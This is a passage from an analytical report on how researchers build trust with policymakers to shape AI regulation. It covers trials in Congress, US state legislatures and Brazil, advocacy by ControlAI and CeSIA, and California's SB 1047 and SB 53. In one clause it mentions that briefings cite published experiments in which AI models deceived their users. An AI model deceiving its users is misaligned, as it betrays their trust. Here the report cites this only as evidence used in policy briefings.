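This kind of contact takes a lot of work. Guillot-Wright moved to the Washington area to watch the programme and observed 24 of its meetings between researchers and staffers. Guillot-Wright and Oliver (2022), in *Improving the influence of evidence in policy creation*, report that scheduling was one of the more tedious jobs, and that the organisers stopped making the training compulsory because researchers could not fit it in. They also note that scholars use the word "relationship" for very different things, from an annual advisory committee to a project of some weeks to a "professional friendship" built on years of trust. The programme's organisers hoped for lasting ties, but the trial followed offices for only about six months, so it was much better suited to testing introductions than trust.

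E-mail reaches far more people but leads to far less contact. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial, SCOPE, in which researchers sent up to 75 short e-mails to 3,034 American state legislators and their staff during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each e-mail linked to a research summary and included an offer to answer questions. On average, a mailing led to two meaningful exchanges, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify, which makes at most about 150 in total. The great majority of the legislators never dealt with a researcher, so SCOPE mainly tested the effect of sending people relevant research.

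### Changing what decision-makers believe

The Congress trial measured beliefs by asking staff to rate, from one to five, how much they valued research for each of three purposes. Staff in the programme's offices rated research for understanding issues (conceptual use) 7 per cent higher than the comparison group did. Crowley and colleagues found no detectable difference for instrumental or strategic use.

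The one positive result is fragile. If the programme had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up about 4 per cent of the time. But the researchers made three such comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck would be about 14 per cent. The people who ran the programme also ran the survey, so some staff may have given favourable answers out of politeness. The questions were also about the value of research in general, so a staffer could rate it more highly without changing her mind about anything to do with children.

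Crowley and colleagues suggest that only conceptual use rose because the programme encouraged open-ended conversation rather than answers to specific questions. The explanation fits Weiss's view of how research usually influences policy, but they offered it only after seeing the results. They would like future versions of the programme to raise instrumental use as well.

An experiment in Brazil gives better evidence that research can change specific beliefs. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in 2,150 municipalities that offered mayors and other local officials the chance to pay for the results of studies measuring whether particular policies worked. The officials were willing to pay, which is more convincing evidence that they value research than a survey answer calling it "very important". When they learned the findings, they updated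 their beliefs. They also valued large studies more than small ones, as people who care about accuracy would.

On average, however, the officials did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. This may have been reasonable for these policies, but it may also mean that busy officials check how big a study is and not whether its results apply to their own town. An adviser who knows the town could help them judge whether the results apply.

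Neither experiment tested a relationship that had lasted for years. A study that came closer followed more than 400 community leaders from schools, police forces, parent groups and similar organisations, who worked with university staff for about five years to reduce drug use among young people. By the end, the leaders were twice as likely as a comparison group to be able to name a programme backed by good evidence, and nearly three times as likely to understand how to run one properly. Crowley and Scott, who lead the Congress programme, describe the study in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The study suggests that long contact can teach people a good deal, but these leaders had joined a project whose whole purpose was to put such programmes into practice, while a minister has many other aims.

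### Changing what they write

Crowley and colleagues also looked at the bills that the offices introduced in the six months after the programme began. Of the 405 bills about children and families, 108 mentioned research. They report that "23.30% more" of the programme's offices than of the comparison offices introduced a bill that mentioned research, and that about 21 per cent fewer introduced one that didn't. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, and their bills had been similar in the six months before the trial. So the programme seems to have affected how the offices wrote these bills, not whether they introduced them.

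The main text gives no margin of error for the bills and does not make clear whether 23.30 per cent is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. To estimate roughly what each would mean, suppose that each group had 46 offices. The paper's percentages fit a total of 92 better than 96, perhaps because four offices dropped out. Across the whole trial, 65 per cent of offices introduced at least one bill on children and families that mentioned research.

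| | If 23.30% is a relative increase | If it is a gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison offices with such a bill | 58% | 54% |
| Programme offices with such a bill | 72% | 77% |
| Gap | 14 points | 23 points |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if the programme had no effect | About 17% | About 2% |

Crowley and Scott later called the difference statistically significant, which fits a gap of 23 points, but the true effect could plausibly be from about 4 to 42 points. A trial with 92 offices can reliably detect only a gap of about 28 points or more. Significant results from small trials also tend to overstate the true effect, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

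A bill could also count as mentioning research without citing any, because the coders included calls for new studies along with citations of studies and statistical results. A bill that ordered an agency to investigate child poverty would qualify even if nobody had read any evidence while writing it.

The developers have since described the trial more confidently than the 2021 paper justifies. In their 2024 summary, Scott and colleagues report that offices placed over 7 per cent more value on scientific evidence. They do not explain that this applied only to conceptual use, or mention that instrumental use did not rise. They also call the study by Guillot-Wright and Oliver independent. Neither researcher helped design or run the programme, but both co-wrote the trial paper.

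We would learn more from a repeat of the trial than from another summary. Crowley and colleagues say that partners in Texas successfully replicated the approach with about 20 state legislators. In *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues (2024) describe how they adapted the programme for Texas, what legislators' priorities were, and how much the researchers knew about policy at the start. The Texas work shows that other people can run the programme, but it does not test whether the programme changes bills.

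The e-mail trial was much larger, but it measured an outcome further removed from lawmaking. Scott and colleagues counted legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 that used any of about 200 research-related phrases. All the legislators sat on health committees, including a comparison group of 1,016 who received no e-mails. Over 16 months, those who received the e-mails wrote 24 per cent more such posts than the comparison group, with a plausible range of 4 to 48 per cent.

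The effect was tiny in absolute terms, with recipients writing an average of 1.59 of these posts and the comparison group 1.36. About 70 per cent of all the legislators wrote none, and the e-mails made no detectable difference to whether a legislator wrote any. The e-mails seem mainly to have given more material to legislators already inclined to talk about research, much as Hall and Deardorff would expect of help from lobbyists.

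One result went the other way, with recipients writing far fewer posts about producing or sharing new research. (The detailed results imply 69 per cent fewer, although the abstract gives 31 per cent.) Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who had just received many studies may have felt less need for new ones. If so, advisers who want governments to fund research might be wary of giving the impression that existing studies are enough.

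Nobody checked whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who misread a study counted as much as one who understood it. Because the comparison group received nothing, the trial cannot show whether it mattered that the e-mails came from named researchers who offered to talk.

### Changing policy

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether research changes policy itself. They told Brazilian mayors about research on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a simple and effective policy. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

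This is instrumental use, and the case met most of Weiss's conditions for it. The decision was well defined, the mayor could make it, and the findings were clear. The letters were also cheap and unlikely to anger anyone powerful. The researchers only had to give the mayors information, and some of the mayors acted on it. When conditions are this good, an adviser may not need much of a relationship with officials, and telling them about a policy can be enough if the only obstacle is that they haven't heard of it.

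There is some evidence that legislators respond to a single briefing too. Scott and colleagues cite an experiment in which legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 per cent more likely to support it. The size of this effect depends on how many would have supported the bill anyway, since an increase from 5 to 8 per cent and an increase from 50 to 80 per cent both fit the description. They also cite an experiment in which bills gained support after legislators discussed them with one another in a bipartisan group. Legislators may therefore learn as much from colleagues as from experts, and a well-briefed legislator can pass on what they learned.

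A bill that gains supporters does not necessarily become law. In the Congress trial, Crowley and colleagues counted the bills that offices introduced, but most bills introduced in Congress are never enacted. Crowley and Scott try to fill this gap with evidence on which bills became law. They report that, over about thirty years, federal bills on mental health and addiction that referred to scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not.

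The second finding is only a correlation, so the two together don't show that meetings with researchers produce laws. A committee chair with a large and experienced staff is likely both to cite more research and to pass more bills. Bills with a real chance of passing may also get more careful drafting, including citations. If these factors explain the correlation, citing a study will not help a bill that lacks a powerful sponsor.

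### What carries over to AI

These trials dealt with child welfare, a pandemic and local taxes, and some of their lessons apply to AI better than others. The most encouraging one is about timing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* argues that new technologies give researchers an opening until politicians divide over them, because offices are still forming their views. In the fellowship study, staff in undecided offices had the most trouble finding evidence and contacts. Many of the parliamentarians García Martínez briefed were probably in this position. Once the parties take sides on an AI question, their staff will mostly want evidence that supports their side.

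The reminder letters suggest that research could quickly change AI policies that one official can adopt alone, at low cost and with few objections. A city official deciding whether to test AI software before buying it is in much the same position as the mayors. A national law requiring companies to get a licence for their most capable AI models would need the agreement of many people, and the companies would lobby against it if they expected to lose money. The Brazilian experiment gives no reason to expect that telling a minister about research would make her 10 percentage points more likely to pass such a law.

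The evidence AI researchers offer is also often different. The mayors learned the results of finished studies and gave more weight to the larger ones. The most serious warnings about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, so no sample can settle them, and forecasts may well change officials' minds less than finished studies do. Researchers have firmer evidence on narrower questions, such as how often a particular model gives dangerous instructions when users ask for them. But an official who ignored where a study came from might assume that a result about one model was true of all of them, and the researcher would have to warn her against this.

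Who makes the contact also matters. The Congress programme used academics who did not lobby, and Scott and colleagues cite research in which policymakers trusted university studies more than material from advocacy groups and think tanks. A campaign group asking legislators to back a particular AI bill cannot assume it would get the same response, and an AI company's policy staff have even less reason to assume so. The evidence from the trials is strongest for academics who are willing to answer whatever question the office has, including questions that do nothing for their own cause.

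Ministries and regulators make much of AI policy, but the trials in Congress and the state legislatures did not include them. Scott and colleagues name agency officials as an audience for future tests. Contact with researchers could affect these officials more than legislators, since an official who is drafting a technical standard needs more detail and can use it directly, or less, since a regulator with its own engineers needs outsiders less.

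Congress is too small for a trial to reliably detect whether meetings with researchers change support for AI legislation, even if the effect were as large as the one in Brazil. Suppose half of all members would support a measure anyway, and meetings raised this to 60 per cent. Researchers would need about 770 offices to have a four in five chance of detecting the effect, and Congress has 535 members. Even if every member took part, the trial would miss the effect about a third of the time, although the meetings would have won more than two dozen votes.

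## How do researchers earn trust and build working relationships?

The trials in Congress and the state legislatures offer little guidance on how to turn a first meeting into a relationship that lasts for years, so researchers depend mostly on advice from people who have done it. This advice is useful but one-sided, because people whose methods failed seldom write about them. Those who succeeded also can't know whether a different approach would have worked as well.

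### From a first e-mail to a second meeting

Practitioners mostly agree that the first step is to have something to show. An aide who gets an e-mail from a stranger will want to know who the sender is, and a published paper or a reply to a government consultation gives the aide something to check. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes a modest example. Orpheus, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had little policy experience before holding 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. The short e-mail requesting a meeting mentioned that Orpheus was preparing a response to a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability.

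Credibility also depends on how researchers speak in meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that a confident manner carries little weight in Parliament and often arouses suspicion, because so many people try to influence it. She advises briefers to know their own subject in detail and to admit when a question falls outside it or when they are unsure.

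Researchers next need to find out who handles the subject. Thomas Kalil, who worked on science and technology policy in the White House for 16 years under Presidents Clinton and Obama, had the motto "Talk to who owns the paper." In Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, he recalls people asking how he had got a line into the State of the Union address. He had talked to the speechwriter. Governments make most decisions through documents, such as bills, executive orders and draft regulations, so an adviser can ask which document would have to change and who is drafting it. Kalil adds that the hard part was getting to know the speechwriter.

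The person with the document may be quite junior. Below the chief of staff, a congressional office usually has a legislative director, then legislative assistants and correspondents, then fellows and interns. Orpheus mostly met assistants and correspondents, but found that some members of Congress rely on an intern who knows the subject. In Britain, *Relationships with policymakers are vital for impact, and they are possible* (Flinders, 2023) tells academics to work out which five or six people need a summary of their research instead of wondering where to hold a launch event. Flinders, a politics professor who has advised both houses of Parliament, finds that officials rarely refuse an invitation to tour a laboratory.

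A first meeting may be easier to get than newcomers expect. Orpheus sent a mass e-mail to staff who covered technology, and an impressive number replied. García Martínez began by picking out parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but found this slow and started writing to many more. It helped both of them that AI was in the news and few offices had anyone who understood it. *Effectively communicating with DC policymakers*, a guide to meetings in Washington, recommends sending a short memo with the meeting request, so that the meeting can focus on questions and next steps.

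If nobody answers, García Martínez writes again, and she says no one has ever been angry with her for it. Repeated e-mails also worked for Long and colleagues, who were asking congressional staff to take a survey. That is a smaller request than a meeting with an advocate, so advocates will probably get fewer replies.

Researchers who bring a prepared talk to a policymaker's office often find that the office wants to discuss something else. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes how a team from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative spent months preparing for a day of short briefings at Westminster. The team had a script of under five minutes on how Britain could secure its own access to the most advanced AI. Few conversations followed the script, because some people wanted to talk about national security and others about skills or economic growth.

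Kalil tried to learn how whole organisations make decisions. In the interview *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he explains that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ends each project after about four years, which frees a quarter of its budget for new ones every year. The director doesn't necessarily choose the new projects, because programme managers arrive with their own ideas. Anyone who wants DARPA to study a new danger should therefore find a first-rate scientist willing to work there. The National Science Foundation funds fields such as physics indefinitely, so it usually needs extra money to start anything new. The same proposal would therefore not suit both agencies.

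The Research-to-Policy Collaboration also starts by listening, and its apparent effect on bills is indirect evidence that this helps. But the trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much listening first contributed.

Officials also need to know what the visitor wants them to do. In *Becoming a policy entrepreneur* (Greenberg, 2023), another interview, Kalil recalls White House visitors telling him that their subject was very important. He would accept this and ask what they wanted from him. They would ask him to make it a priority, but many could not say what that would look like. So he asked them to imagine that the president would call anyone they chose, and to say whom he should call and what he should ask that person to do. García Martínez learned the same lesson when a parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask what they could do about the problem. She now brings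 up possible next steps earlier in the meeting.

A request is easier to grant when the person asking has already done most of the work. Many staff asked Orpheus for draft legislation, but Orpheus had none, and the response to the federal agency ran to more than 20 pages. Halfway through the trip Orpheus began bringing a one-page summary, and would bring a draft bill next time. Kalil did something similar with his own superiors. He would ask the president's science adviser, for example, whether he would send an e-mail to a cabinet secretary if Kalil drafted it.

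Harvard Kennedy School's *Interview Nick Sinai, HKS Adjunct Lecturer* similarly recommends written memos that are "painfully short" and assume the reader knows nothing about the subject. This fits what officials and staff said in the studies by Oliver and colleagues and by Akerlof and colleagues, but neither study tested whether a one-page memo changes more decisions than a ten-page one. The value of a quick answer is more obvious, because advice that arrives after a vote can't influence it.

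The adviser then has to follow up. Another of Kalil's mottos was "People never follow up." The White House would ask somebody to do something and assume the work was under way, when the person had run into an obstacle and told nobody. Kalil set aside time at the end of each meeting to agree on the next step, and checked on it later. García Martínez tries to end each briefing by asking whether a colleague might be interested, and asks for an introduction if that person is hard to reach. A colleague's recommendation probably helps, given the experiment in which bills gained support after legislators discussed them with one another, though that experiment did not involve outside advisers.

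Both García Martínez and Orpheus warn that politeness makes success hard to judge, because staff will not tell visitors that a meeting wasted their time. Both writers therefore look at what people do afterwards, such as sending a draft or introducing a colleague. By that standard, most of Orpheus's meetings were unsuccessful. About 10 per cent of the offices were considering introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Only about four staff members both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill advance, or roughly one for every fifteen meetings. Orpheus thinks finding them accounted for most of the trip's value.

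Even a good relationship may never matter. Orpheus gives the example of a contact who has perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of becoming extremely relevant to AI regulation. If each of the four allies had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one becoming that relevant would be a little under one in five.

### What Kalil's advice takes for granted

Kalil calls people who do this work well policy entrepreneurs. *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (Kalil, 2017) describes a job that runs from spotting an idea and weighing the options to making sure that the government carries out the decision and checks the results. Kalil told Greenberg that an outsider can do much of this work but needs at least one partner inside government.

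Kalil owes much of his success to timing. During the Ebola crisis, he already knew about a DARPA project to cut the time needed to produce protection against a new disease. When the administration asked Congress for emergency money, he got funding for the project added to the request. *Policy Entrepreneurship*, a guide from Renaissance Philanthropy, which he now runs, lists questions to answer before such an opportunity arises, including who would have to approve the idea, what happened when others tried it, and whether the agency has the people to carry it out.

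Kalil's methods may work less well for AI regulation than for the programmes he launched. His best-known success, a federal nanotechnology programme that has spent $38 billion, had no organised opposition when it began, because hardly anyone in government outside the science agencies had heard of the subject. Kalil says contested subjects are much harder, and recalls how fights within the telecoms industry narrowed the options for the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A proposal to restrict what AI companies may build has rich opponents from the start. Kalil also worked in the White House, and people turn up when the White House invites them, so a researcher who copies his follow-up e-mails will not get the same replies.

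### ControlAI's briefings in the British parliament

Kalil's list of questions in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment* includes who would be the most credible messenger for an idea. ControlAI, which started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, relied on the signatories of the 2023 warning about extinction as its messengers, although they weren't in the room.

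Two members of staff usually attend a briefing, which lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez suggests keeping about 80 per cent of the pitch the same and using the rest to try new examples. She recommends trying these on staffers if possible, because they ask more questions than the legislators they work for and say when they are lost. She brings polls and press articles to show that the public cares. She also keeps her arguments simple enough for legislators to repeat, since they have to be able to explain why they support a campaign.

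ControlAI ends with one request, that the parliamentarian publicly support a three-paragraph statement. The statement reports the experts' warning about extinction, says that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez kept the word because she thought a handful of early opinions was too little evidence for changing the central message.

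The first supporters were the hardest to win, because they couldn't point to colleagues who had already signed. After about ten had signed, the number grew steadily with each round of briefings. García Martínez says it began to grow faster at around 40 or 50, as supporters introduced their colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

ControlAI and people close to it have published figures at several points. The first two rows below come from García Martínez's two accounts, and the third comes from Andrea (2026), ControlAI's report on its own results. The last comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), which lgonza wrote with another member of the Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI.

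| Date | Briefings | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 UK parliamentarians | One in three of those met |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings in the UK | Over 100 UK parliamentarians |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in all countries, and over 90 US congressional offices | Over 110 UK parliamentarians, and about one in two of those briefed |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 UK meetings | 125 UK parliamentarians, and 48.5 per cent of those who had not already signed when they met ControlAI |

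The work has also spread abroad. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed members of Congress and their staff more than 100 times since mid-2025.

### What the figures leave out

A success rate of one in two is impressive for a statement that people said nobody would sign. But it applies only to parliamentarians who agreed to a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI, and they were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the e-mails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts the 125 supporters at about 9 per cent of all British parliamentarians. The share of all members whom the briefing would persuade to sign is somewhere between 9 and 50 per cent, and may be nearer the lower figure.

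Briefings also seem to account for only some of the supporters. If each of the 160 or so meetings was with one parliamentarian, a rate of 48.5 per cent would produce about 78 supporters. The remaining 47 or so must have signed by e-mail or before their meeting. By ControlAI's estimate, messages from constituents may explain five to ten of these. Others perhaps followed a colleague's example, as García Martínez describes, or already agreed with the statement.

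The rise from one in three to one in two is hard to interpret for similar reasons. If ControlAI counted both rates the same way, about 60 per cent of the people it met after May 2025 signed. The staff may have become more persuasive with practice. But by then supporters were introducing colleagues, and people tend to introduce those they expect to agree. Some people ControlAI briefed early may also have signed months later. García Martínez herself gives some credit to events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes.

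Nearly all the numbers come from ControlAI. Outsiders can check who has publicly supported the statement, but not how many people refused to sign or never replied. The Torchbearer assessment is not an independent check because, as it discloses, it used ControlAI's data, some of ControlAI's staff founded the community, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians, or 45 a year, compared with ControlAI's 94 a year. ControlAI compares less well when only MPs are counted. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had roughly 46 after 16 months. However, the People's Pledge had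 a popular cause and well-connected leaders, which ControlAI lacked.

Signing the statement also doesn't mean supporting ControlAI's main aim, a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. The statement asks only for binding regulation that the government had already promised, so an MP could sign it and still oppose a ban. What supporters have done since is better evidence of their commitment. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026, with ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

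ControlAI could have measured the effect of its briefings more easily than most organisations. It already planned to contact many parliamentarians, so it could have chosen at random whom to approach first, then compared what was said in Parliament about AI by those it had approached and those it had not yet approached.

### Making yourself useful first

Charbel Segerie, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), also started out by delivering a prepared message. In a 2026 post he calls this approach "the bazooka". The visitor arrives with urgent talking points, treats the meeting as the only chance to make them, and spends little time on what the official needs.

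He later found that he got further as a "useful assistant". The researcher finds out what an official is working on this month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with his own main concern. He might send her a note on a question she is stuck on, or introduce her to someone she ought to know. A typical memo from CeSIA tells an official that she can safely back a measure because another official document already uses the same wording. Weeks or months later, when she has a question closer to the researcher's main concern, she calls him. By then, Segerie says, the researcher has become a trusted adviser and can explain what worries him.

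Researchers who help decision-makers can also put forward their own ideas. CeSIA, for example, helped with the questions that AI companies answer under the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme begun by the G7 group of rich democracies, and made sure that one question covered whistleblower protection.

Most of what Hall and Deardorff say about lobbyists applies to the useful assistant, who saves a busy office time. But this help might make an official uneasy, because the patient enemy in Sobel's model also starts by being helpful on small matters. The adviser can reduce the problem by telling the official early on what he cares about most. Segerie warns that an adviser who never gets round to saying what he believes becomes a sycophant. A commenter on his post who works in French AI policy thinks the role encourages this, because trusted advisers learn not to bring up anything disturbing.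 The commenter would prefer advisers to argue openly for what they think and why.

Segerie's results are no easier to assess than ControlAI's. One of his main measures is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may only show that CeSIA has adapted to them. ControlAI's signatures, at least, can come from people who had never thought about the subject.

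### Hundreds of legislators or four officials

Segerie thinks the bazooka approach can be reasonable in a legislature, where there are hundreds of members to try, but is less suited to the executive, where perhaps three or four people matter and all of them know one another.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that a blunt first meeting wins over one person in three and puts the others off for good. Among the 650 members of the House of Commons, this would produce more than 200 supporters. In a ministry where four people matter, the adviser has about a one in five chance of losing all four if they decide separately. But they probably talk, and if the first one's opinion settles the matter for the rest, the chance of losing all four is two in three. As the commenter on Segerie's post points out, the damage can also spread to other organisations, because officials may turn away the next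 group after one bad briefing.

The patient approach, by contrast, reaches fewer people. ControlAI has about three people working on the UK parliament, and they held some 160 meetings in 16 months. At eight meetings per relationship, they would have reached 20 people. That would more than cover the French officials who matter most on AI, by Segerie's count, but only 3 per cent of the House of Commons.

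In practice the two methods overlap, since an adviser can listen carefully and still ask everyone for the same thing. García Martínez describes a colleague who let an MP queue for coffee even though their meeting was already running late, because people who rush through their talking points seem to want a sale rather than a relationship. She also insists on giving every party the same message.

Whether to brief legislators or ministers' advisers depends on the constitution as well as on numbers. British ministers sit in Parliament, and pressure from their own MPs can force them to act, so briefing backbenchers is a reasonable way to reach the government. In France, according to Segerie, the president is far more powerful, prime ministers often come from outside parliament, and the main AI law was made in Brussels. He would rather brief one adviser in a minister's private office than many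 ordinary members of parliament. International bodies such as the G7 have no real parliament to brief. Segerie isn't completely sure of his preference for advisers, though, and would spend a third of CeSIA's effort on legislators if he had three times the staff.

An adviser who relies on a few officials can lose all their influence at an election, as Segerie admits. Support in a legislature is usually more durable, but not if it comes from one party. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the campaigns in the Torchbearer comparison, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

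Reaching ministers through Parliament is also slow, and AI companies go to ministers directly. The Torchbearer assessment found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. These figures leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers, and ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office. Still, in the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. A large group of backbenchers may eventually make ministers listen to people outside the industry, but ControlAI had gained little time with ministers by the end of 2025.

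Working with Congress takes a mixture of the two methods. Orpheus found that many offices were open to a cold e-mail, but only a few staff could move a bill. A broad first round of outreach is a good way to find those few. After that, an adviser who wants to help write the bill has to behave much more like Segerie's assistant, at least towards those staff.

### How much research does it take?

Segerie tells organisations to do "enough prestige work to earn standing" and then to stop producing more than they need. He thinks people in AI governance publish too much. He accepts that some publications have mattered, above all *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. It reached even the US vice-president, but he calls it a strong exception.

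The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that has since closed, went further in a series of posts that García Martínez quotes. Mass_Driver, who wrote the posts under that name, estimated in May 2025 that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and called this ratio backwards. Mass_Driver argued that the main problem is AI companies' bad incentives, which another paper does nothing to change. Congress also lacked basic information that required no new research. In December 2024, Mass_Driver surprised staff in at least five congressional offices by telling them that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more people and money, though she puts less weight on the ratio.

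People who have worked in government tend to take the same side. In ChinaTalk's *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Kumar Garg, who was Kalil's deputy in the White House, and Remco Zwetsloot, who runs a programme that places experts in government, argue that immersing oneself in the system and building coalitions matter more than academic brilliance. Kalil told Statecraft about colleagues who spent months organising workshops and getting a report on gaps in federal research cleared, then put it online with no idea what should happen next.

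The usual reply is that research creates credible allies. Officials listen to Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent AI scientists, because of his scientific work, and he has probably done more for AI safety than a large number of professional advocates could. Good research might win over another scientist of his standing. Advocates answer that the first eminent supporter transforms a campaign but the tenth adds little. They also argue that anyone who wants to recruit the next Bengio should find out what the likely candidates are unsure about and study that, instead of publishing papers of general interest.

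ControlAI's briefings provide evidence for both sides. They depend on the standing that the signatories earned through decades of research. But a single sentence brought that standing into Parliament. Orpheus helped draft it and thinks that work had more than a hundred times the impact of many other things Orpheus has done.

Which kind of work is scarce matters more than the ratio of researchers to advocates. One good study can serve every legislature in the world, while each legislator needs her own meeting, which favours having more advocates than researchers. But an advocate with no research to draw on soon runs out of answers. García Martínez says that questions from parliamentarians kept her team thinking for months, and her briefings use published experiments in which AI models deceived their users. The scarce work for Orpheus in 2023 was drafting legislation. It had general research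 and willing listeners, but nobody had written the short draft bill that staff had asked for.

Nobody seems to have measured how much published work an adviser needs before officials will trust her. Segerie's "enough" is a guess from experience, and the amount surely varies. A professor with a long record may need no more papers to get a hearing, while an unknown graduate may need two or three good ones, or a well-known employer. Moving academics into advocacy also calls for caution, because some of the trust they enjoy may come from the university jobs they would be leaving.

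## Which AI policies can be traced to trusted experts?

Experts often get credit for AI policies, and some claim it for themselves. Such a claim is well supported only if the expert had access to the decision-makers before they decided, the text of the policy matches the expert's advice, people who took part in the decision confirm the expert's role, and the policy probably wouldn't have been adopted anyway.

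An expert who never reached the decision-makers, directly or through others, almost certainly didn't influence the policy. Contact alone is weak evidence of influence, because ministers meet many people who change nothing. A match between an expert's proposal and the final text is good evidence only when few other people were proposing the same thing. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an adviser influenced a bill, then finds her suggestion in the final version. If the suggestion would have appeared nine times in ten with her influence and six times in ten without it, the chance that she influenced the bill rises only to 60 per cent. If it would have appeared only one time in twenty without her influence, the chance rises to about 95 per cent.

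Participants know things that outsiders don't, but they also have motives for crediting experts. Ministers like to say they followed expert advice, and experts like to tell funders that they influenced policy. It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the expert, since nobody can observe it. The usual substitute is to look at a similar government that did not have the same adviser.

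### California rejects one bill and commissions advice

The fullest record comes from California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, proposed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill addressed frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and covered those that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), comparing the bill with its successor, wrote that developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A new state board would have overseen developers.

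Eminent scientists disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computer science's highest award, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist of similar standing, publicly opposed it in August 2024, warning that it would hurt open-source developers and university researchers. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations also registered their opposition.

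Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and lacked a basis in empirical analysis. These objections differ somewhat from Li's. He and Li both worried about innovation, but that was also the industry's main complaint, so the veto message does not show that expert opponents changed his mind. Their opposition did make the veto easier to defend, because with leading scientists on both sides, Newsom could not be accused of simply ignoring the science.

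He then asked Li to help lead a working group on how California should regulate frontier AI. The other leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They clearly had access to the decision-maker, since he went to them. Li's earlier opposition to SB 1047 probably also made the group more persuasive to sceptics, since few people could suspect her of wanting regulation for its own sake.

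*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions in June 2025, after the group circulated a draft in March. Its reviewers included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe. The group received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society. In Cash and colleagues' terms, this was an effort to secure legitimacy as well as credibility.

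Bommasani and colleagues proposed an approach they called "trust but verify", in which AI companies would disclose more and outsiders would check those disclosures. Like honest brokers, they endorsed no bill. They recalled how tobacco companies suppressed research on smoking and how oil companies kept their own findings about the climate from policymakers. AI companies likewise know far more about their products than anyone else does. In a 2024 index of how much the major developers disclosed, the average score was 31 per cent for how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for the effects of their models once in use.

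### From the report to SB 53

Wiener tried again early in 2025, introducing SB 53 without waiting for the report. He said that he was "closely monitoring" the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The version that passed the state Senate in May kept two ideas from SB 1047: protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. In July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added duties to publish safety practices and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

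| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group's advice (June 2025) | SB 53 as signed (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers write and follow a protocol and publish a redacted copy | Companies disclose risks, safeguards and security practices | Large developers publish a safety framework and must follow it |
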